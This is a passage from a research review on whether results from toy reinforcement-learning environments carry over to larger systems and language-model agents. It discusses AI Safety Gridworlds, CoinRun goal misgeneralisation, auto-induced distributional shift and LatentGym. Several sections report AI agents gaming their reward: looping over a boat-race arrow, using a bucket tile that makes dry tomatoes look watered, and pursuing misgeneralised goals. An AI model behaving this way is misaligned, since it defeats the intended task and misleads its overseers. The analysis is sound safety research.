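The correlation was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 experiments, positive in four others, and 0 in the last, DQN with delayed rewards on Breakout. (Three algorithms, four Atari games and two difficulties, delay and noise, would make 24 experiments.) If each experiment had five settings and the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or more would occur by chance 12 per cent of the time, or in about three of 24 experiments. Nineteen is far more than that, although the experiments aren't independent because they share games and algorithms.

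But chance is a weak standard, because most researchers would expect an agent to do worse with a delay of eight steps than with a delay of one in almost any environment. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a delay lowers the score by 5 per cent in a toy world and 80 per cent in a game, the rankings can still match perfectly.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the best algorithm in the toy world will be the best on Atari. Suppose that, as the delay grows, DQN's score falls from 10 to 8 to 6 in the toy world while A3C's falls from 9 to 5 to 1. On Atari, DQN's scores might be 50, 40 and 30 and A3C's 90, 80 and 70. Each algorithm's scores have a correlation of 1 between the two settings, yet DQN scores higher at every delay in the toy world and lower at every delay on Atari. To test whether the toy world can help choose between algorithms, a researcher would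 have to rank the algorithms in both settings and compare the rankings. Ideally, the test would include many algorithms, because two or three can easily end up in the same order by chance.

### Why a good setting may need to change

Rajan and colleagues expect only high-level insights to carry over from toy worlds, which is why they warn against copying hyperparameters, the settings that the researcher chooses before training. The discount factor illustrates the problem. It applies once per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, a reward 10 seconds away counts for 37 per cent of its size. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the same reward is 200 steps away and counts for only 13 per cent. To give it the same weight as before, the researcher has to use

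$$\gamma' = \gamma^{\Delta t' / \Delta t} = 0.99^{0.5} \approx 0.995$$

where $\Delta t$ and $\Delta t'$ are the old and new step lengths. The number 0.99 doesn't carry over from one environment to the other, but the formula does.

Few settings have such a simple formula. In the Rainbow comparison, the agents in the control tasks used a learning rate of 0.001, updated their weights from 128 past steps at a time, and stored 50,000 past steps. The corresponding values for MinAtar were 0.00025, 32 and 100,000. Obando-Ceron and Castro evidently didn't rely on one set of values for both, though this doesn't prove that each value was the best for its environment.

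Some algorithms need less careful tuning than others. DQN did worse when it learned from batches of fewer than 64 past steps, while Rainbow did about equally well with small and large batches. DQN was also sensitive to the learning rate on CartPole, an easy task. If a researcher copies settings from a toy world, a sensitive algorithm may fail in the larger environment only because the settings don't suit it. To compare environments fairly, researchers have to put similar effort into tuning each algorithm in both.

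### Learning rules discovered in toy worlds

People designed the algorithms in these comparisons, but researchers have also had computers discover algorithms in small environments, then tested those algorithms on larger tasks. This is a demanding test of whether the small environments contain the right problems, because the computer develops the algorithm from them alone.

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a neural network to serve as the update rule for other agents. They called it Learned Policy Gradient, or LPG. Each agent has a policy $\pi$ and produces a vector $y$ of 30 numbers for every state. Nobody tells the agent what these numbers should mean. The rule reads the agent's recent rewards, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of each chosen action, and the vectors for the current and next states.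 It then produces two targets, $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$, and the agent changes its weights in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat\pi - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves the agent's vector toward the target $\hat y$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between them and $\alpha_y$ sets how strongly the term acts.

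Many agents learn with the same rule, each in its own environment, and an outer training process adjusts the rule's weights so that the agents earn more reward after learning. The rule takes as input the probability of the action the agent took, but not the action itself or the observations. It can therefore train an agent to play Atari even if it has only trained agents in grids before.

Oh and colleagues used 15 toy environments: five grids with objects in fixed places, five grids with objects in random places, and five chains in which the first action determines the reward at the end, as in bsuite's "umbrella length". Most of the agents were simple tables. The rule learned to use the 30 numbers much like a value function. On new grids, a small network could recover the true values from them almost as accurately as from ordinary TD learning. It could also recover the values for other discount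 factors, which it couldn't do from TD learning's single number.

Agents that used the rule did better than humans in 14 Atari games. That number rose as Oh and colleagues trained the rule on more toy environments, and the chains with delayed rewards made a particularly large difference. This suggests that the choice of toy environments matters as well as their number. Training only on immediate rewards does not favor rules that can pass a reward back over many steps.

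LPG beat A2C, a standard algorithm designed by people, in most of the toy environments. The rule was still useful on Atari, but LPG did worse than A2C there overall. It won in a few games, such as Tutankham, but learned slowly in Breakout and settled on a poor policy too early in Yars' Revenge.

This reversal has at least two possible causes. Atari games are more complex than the toy worlds, and they are also new to LPG, which was trained on those toy worlds. Researchers could separate the causes by comparing LPG and A2C in new kinds of small worlds. If LPG did worse than A2C there too, the problem would be that it had specialised in its training worlds. If it still did better, the complexity of Atari would be a more likely cause.

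The Atari results also depended partly on human choices. While the rule was training in the toy worlds, a program automatically chose the learning rate and $\alpha_y$ for each agent. For the Atari games, Oh and colleagues reused the rule but had to choose these settings by hand.

### Formulas that a search found

A discovered rule can be a formula instead of a neural network. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for formulas for the loss that an agent minimizes. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from scratch on simple control tasks and grids. When it started from DQN, it found two new algorithms that also performed well on other control tasks, other grids and Atari games.

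The new algorithms behaved like recent methods that people had designed to correct overestimation. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for the next state, which tends to be too high by chance. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0. This error comes from the update rule and can occur in any environment with noisy estimates, which may be why a correction that worked in small tasks also helped on Atari. Rajan and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way. The algorithms they tested apply the same equations in every environment, so a weakness in those equations is likely to appear in large environments as well as small ones.

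### Discovery in more complex worlds

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, including several members of the LPG team, published new discovered rules in *Nature* in 2025 (*disco rl*). This time, they trained the main rules only on complex environments. They trained the first, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two sets of tasks it hadn't encountered: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, which consists of 3D tasks. They then added both sets to the training environments to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban.

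The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. They also worked for agents with many more weights than those used for discovery. According to Oh and colleagues, discovery improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments. All three increase from Disco57 to Disco103, so comparing these rules can't isolate the effect of complexity. The *Nature* paper also reports a rule trained on 57 grid-world tasks instead of Atari games. Comparing that rule with Disco57 tests the effect of complexity more directly because the number of environments is the same, although the Atari games may also be more varied than the grids.

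The improvement from LPG to Disco57 is weaker evidence about the effect of complexity, because the newer project also used a different method and far more computation. But it casts doubt on the hope Oh and colleagues raised in 2020 that a small, carefully designed set of environments might be enough, since the approach that now works best uses a large and varied set.

Different approaches to discovery are also hard to compare. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complained of a severe lack of such comparisons. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the discovered algorithms the same optimiser and policy network (two layers of 256 units) as the standard algorithms PPO and SAC, so any difference in performance should come from the learning rule. This useful control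 would also help when comparing small and large environments, where researchers often change the network along with the task. But they would need to repeat the comparison with larger networks, because a rule that works best with 256 units per layer may not work best with thousands.

### Tuning an algorithm to its test

A rule trained on 15 worlds may come to depend on features that only those worlds share. Researchers can cause the same problem when they design an algorithm by hand. If they try many versions in one environment and keep the best, they are likely to choose one that suits that environment unusually well. This overfitting to the evaluation environment can happen even if every agent starts training with random weights.

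Suppose a researcher tests ten versions of an algorithm in one environment. Their average performance across environments has a standard deviation of 10 points, and how well each version suits the test environment adds independent variation of the same size. If both are normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average version is about 22 points in the test environment but only 11 in a new one. If all the versions were equally good in general, the winner would still lead by about 15 points in the test environment but have no expected lead elsewhere.

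More runs in the same environment can't correct this, just as they can't correct a narrow choice of worlds. Researchers have to make their choices in one set of environments and report results from another, as the DiscoRL team did with Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Toy worlds make this practical because a program can generate as many new ones as researchers need. In their main delay experiments, Rajan and colleagues repeated the training ten times in one generated world, but they report that agents behaved similarly in other worlds with the same difficulty settings.

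Results in large environments can also depend on quirks of the environment. Q\*bert contains a bug that lets an agent score a huge number of points, and in Breakout an agent can score quickly by making a hole through the wall of bricks. An algorithm that finds one of these may rank far above other algorithms without being better at learning in general. If a toy result doesn't match the result in one of these games, the game result may be the misleading one.

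### Missing failures

Published comparisons probably make transfer look more common than it is, because a researcher whose new method works in a grid but fails on Atari may drop the project. If half of all findings from toy environments hold in larger ones, and researchers publish 90 per cent of the findings that hold and 30 per cent of those that don't, then three-quarters of the published findings will hold.

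This problem is less likely to affect the MDP Playground and RUDDER results. The 24 correlations from MDP Playground include the weak ones, and the RUDDER results cover all 52 Atari games that its developers tested. But the developers of a toy environment have an interest in showing that its results carry over. Researchers could get a more reliable estimate by choosing a set of findings from toy environments in advance, testing all of them in larger environments, and publishing every result.

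| Finding | Small setting | Large setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining Rainbow's six additions works best overall | Four control tasks and five MinAtar games | Atari, in the original study | Held |
| Distributional learning improves DQN | Hurt on Acrobot and Freeway | Helped on Atari | Did not hold in every task |
| Adam with squared error is the best combination for DQN | Four control tasks and five MinAtar games | 60 Atari games | Held |
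| An intermediate time step works best | Pushing an object to a target | HalfCheetah | Held, with a larger effect |
| Delaying rewards makes performance worse | Worlds with eight states | Four Atari games | Strong in Q\*bert, often absent in Breakout |
| LPG beats A2C | The 15 toy worlds that trained LPG | Atari | Reversed overall, though LPG won a few games |
| Two algorithms evolved from DQN perform well | Control tasks and grids | Atari | Held |

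## Do failures found in simple environments recur in more capable systems?

Failures are harder to trace from simple environments to larger ones than learning algorithms are, because a larger system may make the same mistake for a different reason. An agent that walks into lava may have memorised a route that used to be safe, or it may have misread the map, and these problems need different fixes. To find out whether a failure has recurred, researchers have to compare the causes of the mistakes as well as the scores.

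### Lava that moves by one square

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grids that each isolate one safety problem. In the lava world, the agent has to cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach a goal. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step, and loses 50 for stepping into the lava, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The lava stays in the same place throughout training, but in the test the bridge is one square higher or lower.

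The agent observes the whole grid at every step, so the lava's new position is visible to it. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C for a million steps, with 20 runs of each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. With some tuning, both algorithms learned to perform well in training, though the paper gives only curves for this, not averages. A good route earns about 40. After the lava moved, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5.

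These averages are lower than the score for walking straight into the lava. An agent that falls in on its fifth step scores −55, while one that never reaches the goal or the lava scores −100. If every episode ended in one of these two ways, about 39 per cent of Rainbow's episodes and 52 per cent of A2C's ran out of time. This fits what Leike and colleagues saw: some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The score combines a dangerous failure with a harmless one, and the harmless one scores lower. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) separates the two in its own lava grids by counting the layouts where the agent ends up in lava and treating a timeout as an acceptable failure.

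The agents probably failed because a fixed route worked every time in training, so nothing rewarded them for checking where the lava was. Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would pass. One reacts to the lava it observes, and the other leaves a margin for error by taking the route that stays furthest from the lava in the training layout. Training on many layouts would also help, but then a moved bridge would no longer be a new kind of situation.

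*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) calls such grids "minimal safety checks" because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to behave safely in a more complex world. The paper claims much less for a pass, since a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. As with the memory tests, failure in a grid suggests failure in the larger world only if the agent gets no extra help there. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) adds a program that checks the agent's planned moves several steps ahead and replaces unsafe ones, and reports that this approach copes with shifts in conditions without further training. But the program needs a reliable model of which moves are safe, which is easier to supply for a grid than for a city street.

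### Language models in the lava world

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same grids to language models as text, with letters for the lava and the goal. The prompt told each model which letter represented it and which four moves it could make, but not what it was supposed to achieve. The models had no training on the task. Each model played 100 episodes in total across five random seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode. The last column below is an estimate that assumes every episode ended at about +40 or −55.

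| Model | Average reward | Implied share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | Almost none |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 51% |

It is tempting to conclude that the brittleness of 2017 has survived in far larger systems. Çağatan and Zhao do describe these as failures under shift. But the models had never learned a route through one layout, so there was no earlier layout for the lava to have moved from. In a failed episode that they examined, GPT-5-mini walked below the lava, reasoned that it had reached the gap at the end, and moved up one column too soon. It knew that lava was dangerous and tried to avoid it, but it miscounted the columns. The A2C and Rainbow agents received the grid as a matrix of numbers and had no text to misread. The behaviour is similar, but the mechanism is different. (All four models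 date from 2025, so newer ones may count columns better.)

The smaller models in the same study come closer to a repeat of the original experiment, because Çağatan and Zhao trained them in the lava world. They used four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their training method, GRPO, runs the same situation several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest of the group. The models began with average scores between −52 and −60, and training raised both their reward and their validation scores at every size. If validation used the moved lava, as the original test did, brittleness did not recur, but the paper doesn't make explicit whether it did.

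A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a language model on one layout, then test it on that layout and on one with the lava moved, presenting each grid both as rows of letters and as a list of coordinates. A model that misreads text would fail on both layouts and do better with coordinates. A model that had memorised a route would fail only when the lava had moved, whichever format was used.

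### A coin that is no longer at the end

The lava agents lost their competence when the world changed, whereas an agent with goal misgeneralisation stays competent but uses its skills for the wrong end. The training reward is correct, and the agent earns plenty of it. Under new conditions, the agent acts as if it had been pursuing something else that correlated with the reward during training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A PPO agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the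 coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, which makes it hard to interpret how often it misses them. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may come merely from the standard agent's skill at staying alive. When the standard agent missed the coin, it carried on to the right.

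Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, checked this by repeating the experiment with another learning algorithm and making the coin invisible. The agent's reward barely changed, so its successes with a visible coin were probably accidents too. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it. Their agent may have learned a weak attraction to the coin alongside a strong tendency to move right.

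Langosco and colleagues' agent did much better in the test when just 2 per cent of its training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more variation helped further. This is surprising, because those levels hardly change the reward for running right. If a policy of running right hits a random coin 55 per cent of the time, it misses 45 per cent of the coins in 2 per cent of the levels, or fewer than one coin in a hundred overall, and its average reward falls from 10 to about 9.9. That small loss was enough to steer training toward the coin. Shah and colleagues' agent learned to find coins everywhere in the level when the training coins were placed anywhere in the last fifth.

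But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and the agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

### What had the CoinRun agent learned?

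An agent that runs to the end of the level could be pursuing either of two goals, moving right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated them by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. PPO also trains a critic, a second output that estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The part of the network that chose actions had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, and neither had learned much about the coin.

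Langosco and colleagues also wanted a definition that didn't rely on an observer's impression of what an agent is after. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the world. In the first, the policy is pursuing some reward function $R$. In the second, it is a "device" $d$, a fixed rule that need not aim at anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

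Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-directed explanation than under the device explanation. They tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. By this standard the erratic lava agents would probably count as devices. The sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments, so for CoinRun the diagnosis relies on tests like the permeable wall.

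Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would let it succeed. Without this condition, an agent that couldn't see coins in the middle of a level would count as having the wrong goal when it really lacked an ability.

### From coins to language models

The closest match to CoinRun in a richer environment is an agent that another team built to learn by imitation. It moves through a 3D landscape with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and following it worked very well. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe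 its own past rewards, so the penalties gave it evidence that something had changed.

This failure seems to have the same mechanism as the coin failure. In training, following the partner coincided with visiting the spheres in the right order, just as moving right coincided with reaching the coin, and the failure appeared when the two no longer coincided. The agent's builders suggested training with a wider range of partners, the same remedy as moving the coin. If that works and more training with reliable partners doesn't, the case for a shared mechanism would be very strong.

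Shah and colleagues' main language-model example uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten sample dialogues in which the model had to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every sample had two unknowns, so the model always asked for their values before answering. With one or three unknowns, Gopher behaved sensibly. With none, it often asked a pointless question first, such as what the value of 6 was. As in CoinRun, the examples fit two rules, "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something, then answer". But Gopher picked up its rule from the prompt, with its weights fixed, rather than through reinforcement learning, and the prompt also told it to give the answer once all values were known.

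Their other example is doubtful, as they admit. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so being informative rarely conflicted with being harmless. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training, and may have rewarded advice like this. In that case, the fault was in the reward, because the model learned the behavior it was rewarded for.

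In the boat race, another of Leike and colleagues' grids, the agent is meant to sail laps around a track and earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn the same amount by stepping back and forth over one arrow. A2C and Rainbow did this in 2017, and in the 2026 results so did the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters after GRPO training. The agents scored well on a reward that was wrong to begin with, so this recurring failure is not goal misgeneralisation.

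Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to poor exploration, saying the models found a locally rewarding habit so quickly that they never tried a lap. Their results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that laps earned only slightly more reward than looping. The looping models earned about 22 per episode, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the task, earned 24. Even a model that explored thoroughly would have gained little by switching to laps. Çağatan and Zhao could test their explanation by showing the models a few completed laps during training. If the models went back to looping, the cause would be the reward rather than poor exploration.

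It is hard to show that a language model learned a wrong goal from a correct reward, because outsiders rarely know the reward or which situations the training covered. Researchers would need to train two versions of the model themselves, one where a feature always accompanies the intended goal and one where that feature varies. In CoinRun, they could do this by changing a single setting.

### An agent that changes its own future inputs

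In the cases so far, the designer changed the environment, but an agent's own actions can also change what it later encounters, and it may learn to exploit this. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks better by making its readers' tastes more predictable.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, devised a unit test for this, meaning a check so small that a failure has a clear meaning. At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but its partner is itself one step later. Defecting brings more reward now, and cooperating improves the situation that the agent will face next. Suppose that defecting earns 1 immediately and that cooperating earns nothing now but adds 2 to the next reward:

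$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{defect}] + 2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}]$$

An agent that always defects earns 1 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 2. With discount factor $\gamma$, cooperating is worthwhile if $2\gamma > 1$. The designer sets $\gamma$ to 0, so the agent should care only about the immediate reward and always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it means the agent has learned to shape its own future after the designer tried to remove the incentive.

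The way researchers select agents can bring the incentive back. In population-based training, many agents learn side by side, and copies of the best periodically replace the worst. Over 100 steps, a cooperator earns about 200 and a defector 100, so the selection step copies the cooperator even though each agent's own learning rule favours defecting. Krueger and colleagues found that agents trained this way sometimes failed the test.

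Q-learning sometimes failed too, even without an outer loop. Hidden state can cause this. Suppose the agent doesn't observe its previous action and tends to repeat itself, so that 90 per cent of its cooperative moves follow another cooperative move, compared with 10 per cent of its defections. Its average reward is then $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ when it cooperates and $1 + 2 \times 0.1 = 1.2$ when it defects. The agent credits its current action with reward produced by the previous one, so cooperating appears to give the higher immediate reward, although defecting would earn 1 more at any given step.

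Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. Anything a cooperator does for the future then benefits another learner, so defectors do better than cooperators. The agents passed with this change. They also built a toy model of content recommendation, in which systems with a strong outer loop improved their performance by changing the users they would later serve. This model was built to have the same mechanism, but it was small and its users were simulated.

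In other environments, agents cause shifts in their own inputs without this incentive. In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. As it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. This agent changed its future inputs by accident, whereas the agent in the unit test does so because it increases its reward.

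Evidence from language models is also easy to misread. In the tomato-watering grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. Stepping onto a bucket tile makes every tomato look watered, even if it is dry. A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket. When Çağatan and Zhao gave this grid to language models, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 for tomatoes that looked watered and 3.4 for tomatoes that were watered, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.7 and 3.6. The two figures were equal for Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

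The gap shows that the GPT models spent time on the bucket. It doesn't show that they were altering their observations to gain reward, because the prompt contained no reward and the models had no training on the task. They may have misidentified the bucket as a goal. In the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking received an excellent safety score only because it misidentified a tile that could shut it down as an item to collect, and walked onto it. The language models reproduced the 2017 agents' behaviour in the tomato environment, but probably for a different reason. A better test would be to train them on the visible reward and measure whether they used the bucket more. Changing the bucket's symbol while keeping its effect would also be a better test.

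In a real recommender, a change in users' tastes wouldn't be enough to show the mechanism either, because any recommender influences what people like. The company could compare two versions of its selection process. The first would judge each candidate system on the users it had been serving. The second would rotate users between candidates, as in context swapping, so that no system benefited from its own influence. If tastes shifted less under the second version, the first had been rewarding the shift.

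### Were these environments built to fail?

A fair objection is that researchers arranged most of these failures. Leike and colleagues trained agents on a single lava layout, then moved the lava for the test. Langosco and colleagues trained theirs with the cheese always in one corner of a maze game where its position normally varies. Krueger and colleagues chose payoffs that reward the behaviour they were looking for. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation, and that such examples are little evidence of how likely it is.

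An environment designed to produce a failure still shows that the failure is possible, which is the first of the three kinds of claim that a toy experiment can support. The CoinRun experiment showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal despite a correct reward and training on 100,000 varied levels. Researchers can also remove a suspected cause from a designed environment to learn what the failure depends on, as they did in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels. The environment doesn't have to be typical for either use.

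The sphere-following agent is a partial answer to the objection, because its builders weren't trying to produce a failure. But it became an example because somebody noticed that it failed. Nobody collects the agents that generalised well, so a list of failures, whether accidental or deliberate, can't show how often agents fail to generalise.

Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how common these failures are by listing the features that stayed fixed during training, varying them at test time, and counting how many lead to the wrong goal. If researchers tested 30 features picked at random from the list and found no failures, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 per cent of the listed features would cause one. The result would depend heavily on the list, since nobody can write down everything that stays constant in training, and the missing features may be the ones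 that matter. Even so, the test would use a random sample rather than hand-picked examples, and researchers could repeat it with larger models to see whether the failure rate rises or falls with size.

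## What do toy environments reveal about language-model agents?

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned only from its training levels, whereas a language model has trained on text about binary search, slot machines and locked doors before its first test. The model's weights usually stay fixed during the test, so it adapts through its context, the text record of its observations and actions so far. A model that wins its first game may only be using what it learned in training. If it plays better once its context contains clues about the particular world it is in, that is evidence that it has adapted.

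Luo and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement-learning environments. They describe a field that has split into work that builds on the prior knowledge of language models and work that trains agents to generalise within a particular domain.

DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent, 2023) learned to adapt without such knowledge. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on a huge range of tasks in simulated 3D worlds, where hidden rules determined, for example, what two objects turned into when they touched. The agent had several attempts at each task and a transformer memory that carried over between attempts. After training, it could work out an unfamiliar task within minutes, about as quickly as human players, with its weights fixed. AdA learned to experiment because its training tasks rewarded experimenting. A language model learns mostly from text, which may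 not teach the same habit.

### Number games that share a hidden pattern

Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, test this habit with short text games. The model plays ten games in a row, all connected by a hidden pattern, and its context keeps the record of earlier games. In number guessing, it has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the target is higher or lower. In one version, all ten targets come from the same three numbers. A model that finds the target on guess $t$ earns

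$$r = 1 - 0.02\,t$$

and one that hasn't found it after 30 guesses earns nothing. Binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess, takes nine guesses on average and earns 0.82. A player who knows the three numbers can start with the middle one. If that is wrong, the reply shows which of the other two is right, so the player needs 1.67 guesses on average and earns 0.97.

Mittal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have successors. When the prompt didn't mention a pattern, the models repeatedly began later games with binary search. Claude was still doing so in the ninth game, although the target was always 592, 781 or 926. The researchers call this adaptation neglect. They also found it in bandit games, where the model tries five buttons with different chances of a reward and has to name the best one. The same button was best every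 time, but the model didn't use this pattern.

The models had reason to test for a pattern even without strong evidence of one. Guessing an earlier target adds at most about one turn if it's wrong and saves about eight if it's right, so it is worth trying whenever the chance of a repeat is above one in nine. After several repeats, the chance is far higher than that.

Other models identified the pattern but failed to use it. In one run, the targets lay between 1,400 and 2,400, while the prompt gave a range of 365 to 10,365. By the tenth game, Gemini had written that all the earlier targets were between 1,461 and 2,278. It then guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range, and needed 12 more turns. This failure has little to do with memory, since Gemini had just stated the narrower range.

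Describing the pattern in the prompt sometimes made models perform worse. In a bandit game with a repeated rule reversal, the best button alternated between the first and the last. Models given a description of the pattern sometimes kept choosing one button, which is right only in every second game. Mittal and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models applying the information too rigidly, but the wording may also have contributed. Their sample description for the simpler bandit, where one button is always best, mentions only "a consistent pattern of buttons across games". If they described the alternating game similarly, choosing one button every time would be an understandable misreading.

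### Can training teach a model to adapt across games?

Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. Single-task training rewarded it for individual games, and cross-task training rewarded it for the total over ten connected games. In number guessing, the original model earned 2.23 over ten games, the single-task model 3.36, and the cross-task model 5.78.

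Much of that improvement may be plain skill at the game. A program that used binary search and ignored the pattern would earn about 8.2 with a range of 1,000, or 7.5 with the range of 10,000 that some versions use. Even the cross-task model earned less than that. The original model averaged 0.18 in the final game. Any solved game earns at least 0.40, so the model must have failed to find the number more than half the time.

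The change from the first game to the last is better evidence of adaptation, because a model that's just good at guessing numbers should do equally well in both. The cross-task model's reward rose by 75 per cent, while the single-task model's fell by 11 per cent and the original model's by 18 per cent.

To find out whether the trained model gathers better evidence or uses evidence better, Mittal and colleagues let one model play the first $K$ games and then handed its record to another. The score is the reward in the remaining games:

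$$R_{\text{tail}}(A \to B) = \sum_{i=K+1}^{10} r_i$$

where $A$ gathered the evidence and $B$ used it. Replacing the single-task model with the cross-task model as the player of the early games raised later rewards by between 1 and 17 per cent. Replacing it as the player of the later games raised them by between 13 and 30 per cent. This suggests that the cross-task model mainly makes better use of its record, but the second comparison also includes any difference in ordinary playing skill. Giving both models an empty record at game $K+1$ would show how large that difference is.

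They also trained a model on several kinds of game at once, and tested versions that had never practised the game in question. These are the total rewards over ten games:

| Game | Original model | Trained only on the other three games | Trained on all four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

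Some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar games, but the gain was at most a quarter of what the model got from practising the same game. The comparison also lacks a single-task model, so the small gains could come from getting better at text games in general.

The secretary game illustrates how training can narrow the range of hidden patterns an agent looks for. The model sees 20 scores one at a time and has to accept one without going back. Training used three patterns, in which the best score always came first, always came second, or was the only one above 0.6. In the test, the scores followed a new pattern and always rose, so the best one came last. A player who noticed this would earn 10 over ten games. The original, single-task and cross-task models all earned between 4.3 and 4.5. None of the training patterns required waiting for the last score, so cross-task training may have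 taught the model to look for a good early score rather than for whatever pattern the scores follow.

More information during training wasn't always better either. Models that learned only whether they had succeeded in each game maintained their performance when the type of feedback changed, while models that always saw the correct answer in training lost 0.509 points when they no longer had it. The first group probably had to learn to find clues in their own play.

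### A grid with several kinds of change

Each sequence in LatentGym has one hidden fact, and the games are otherwise reliable. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines hidden state with several kinds of change. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the five-by-five area around itself, and up to a fifth of the squares may be shown incorrectly. Moves sometimes fail. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another part of the grid every 50. After 100 steps, its movements become less reliable and looking around carries a larger penalty.

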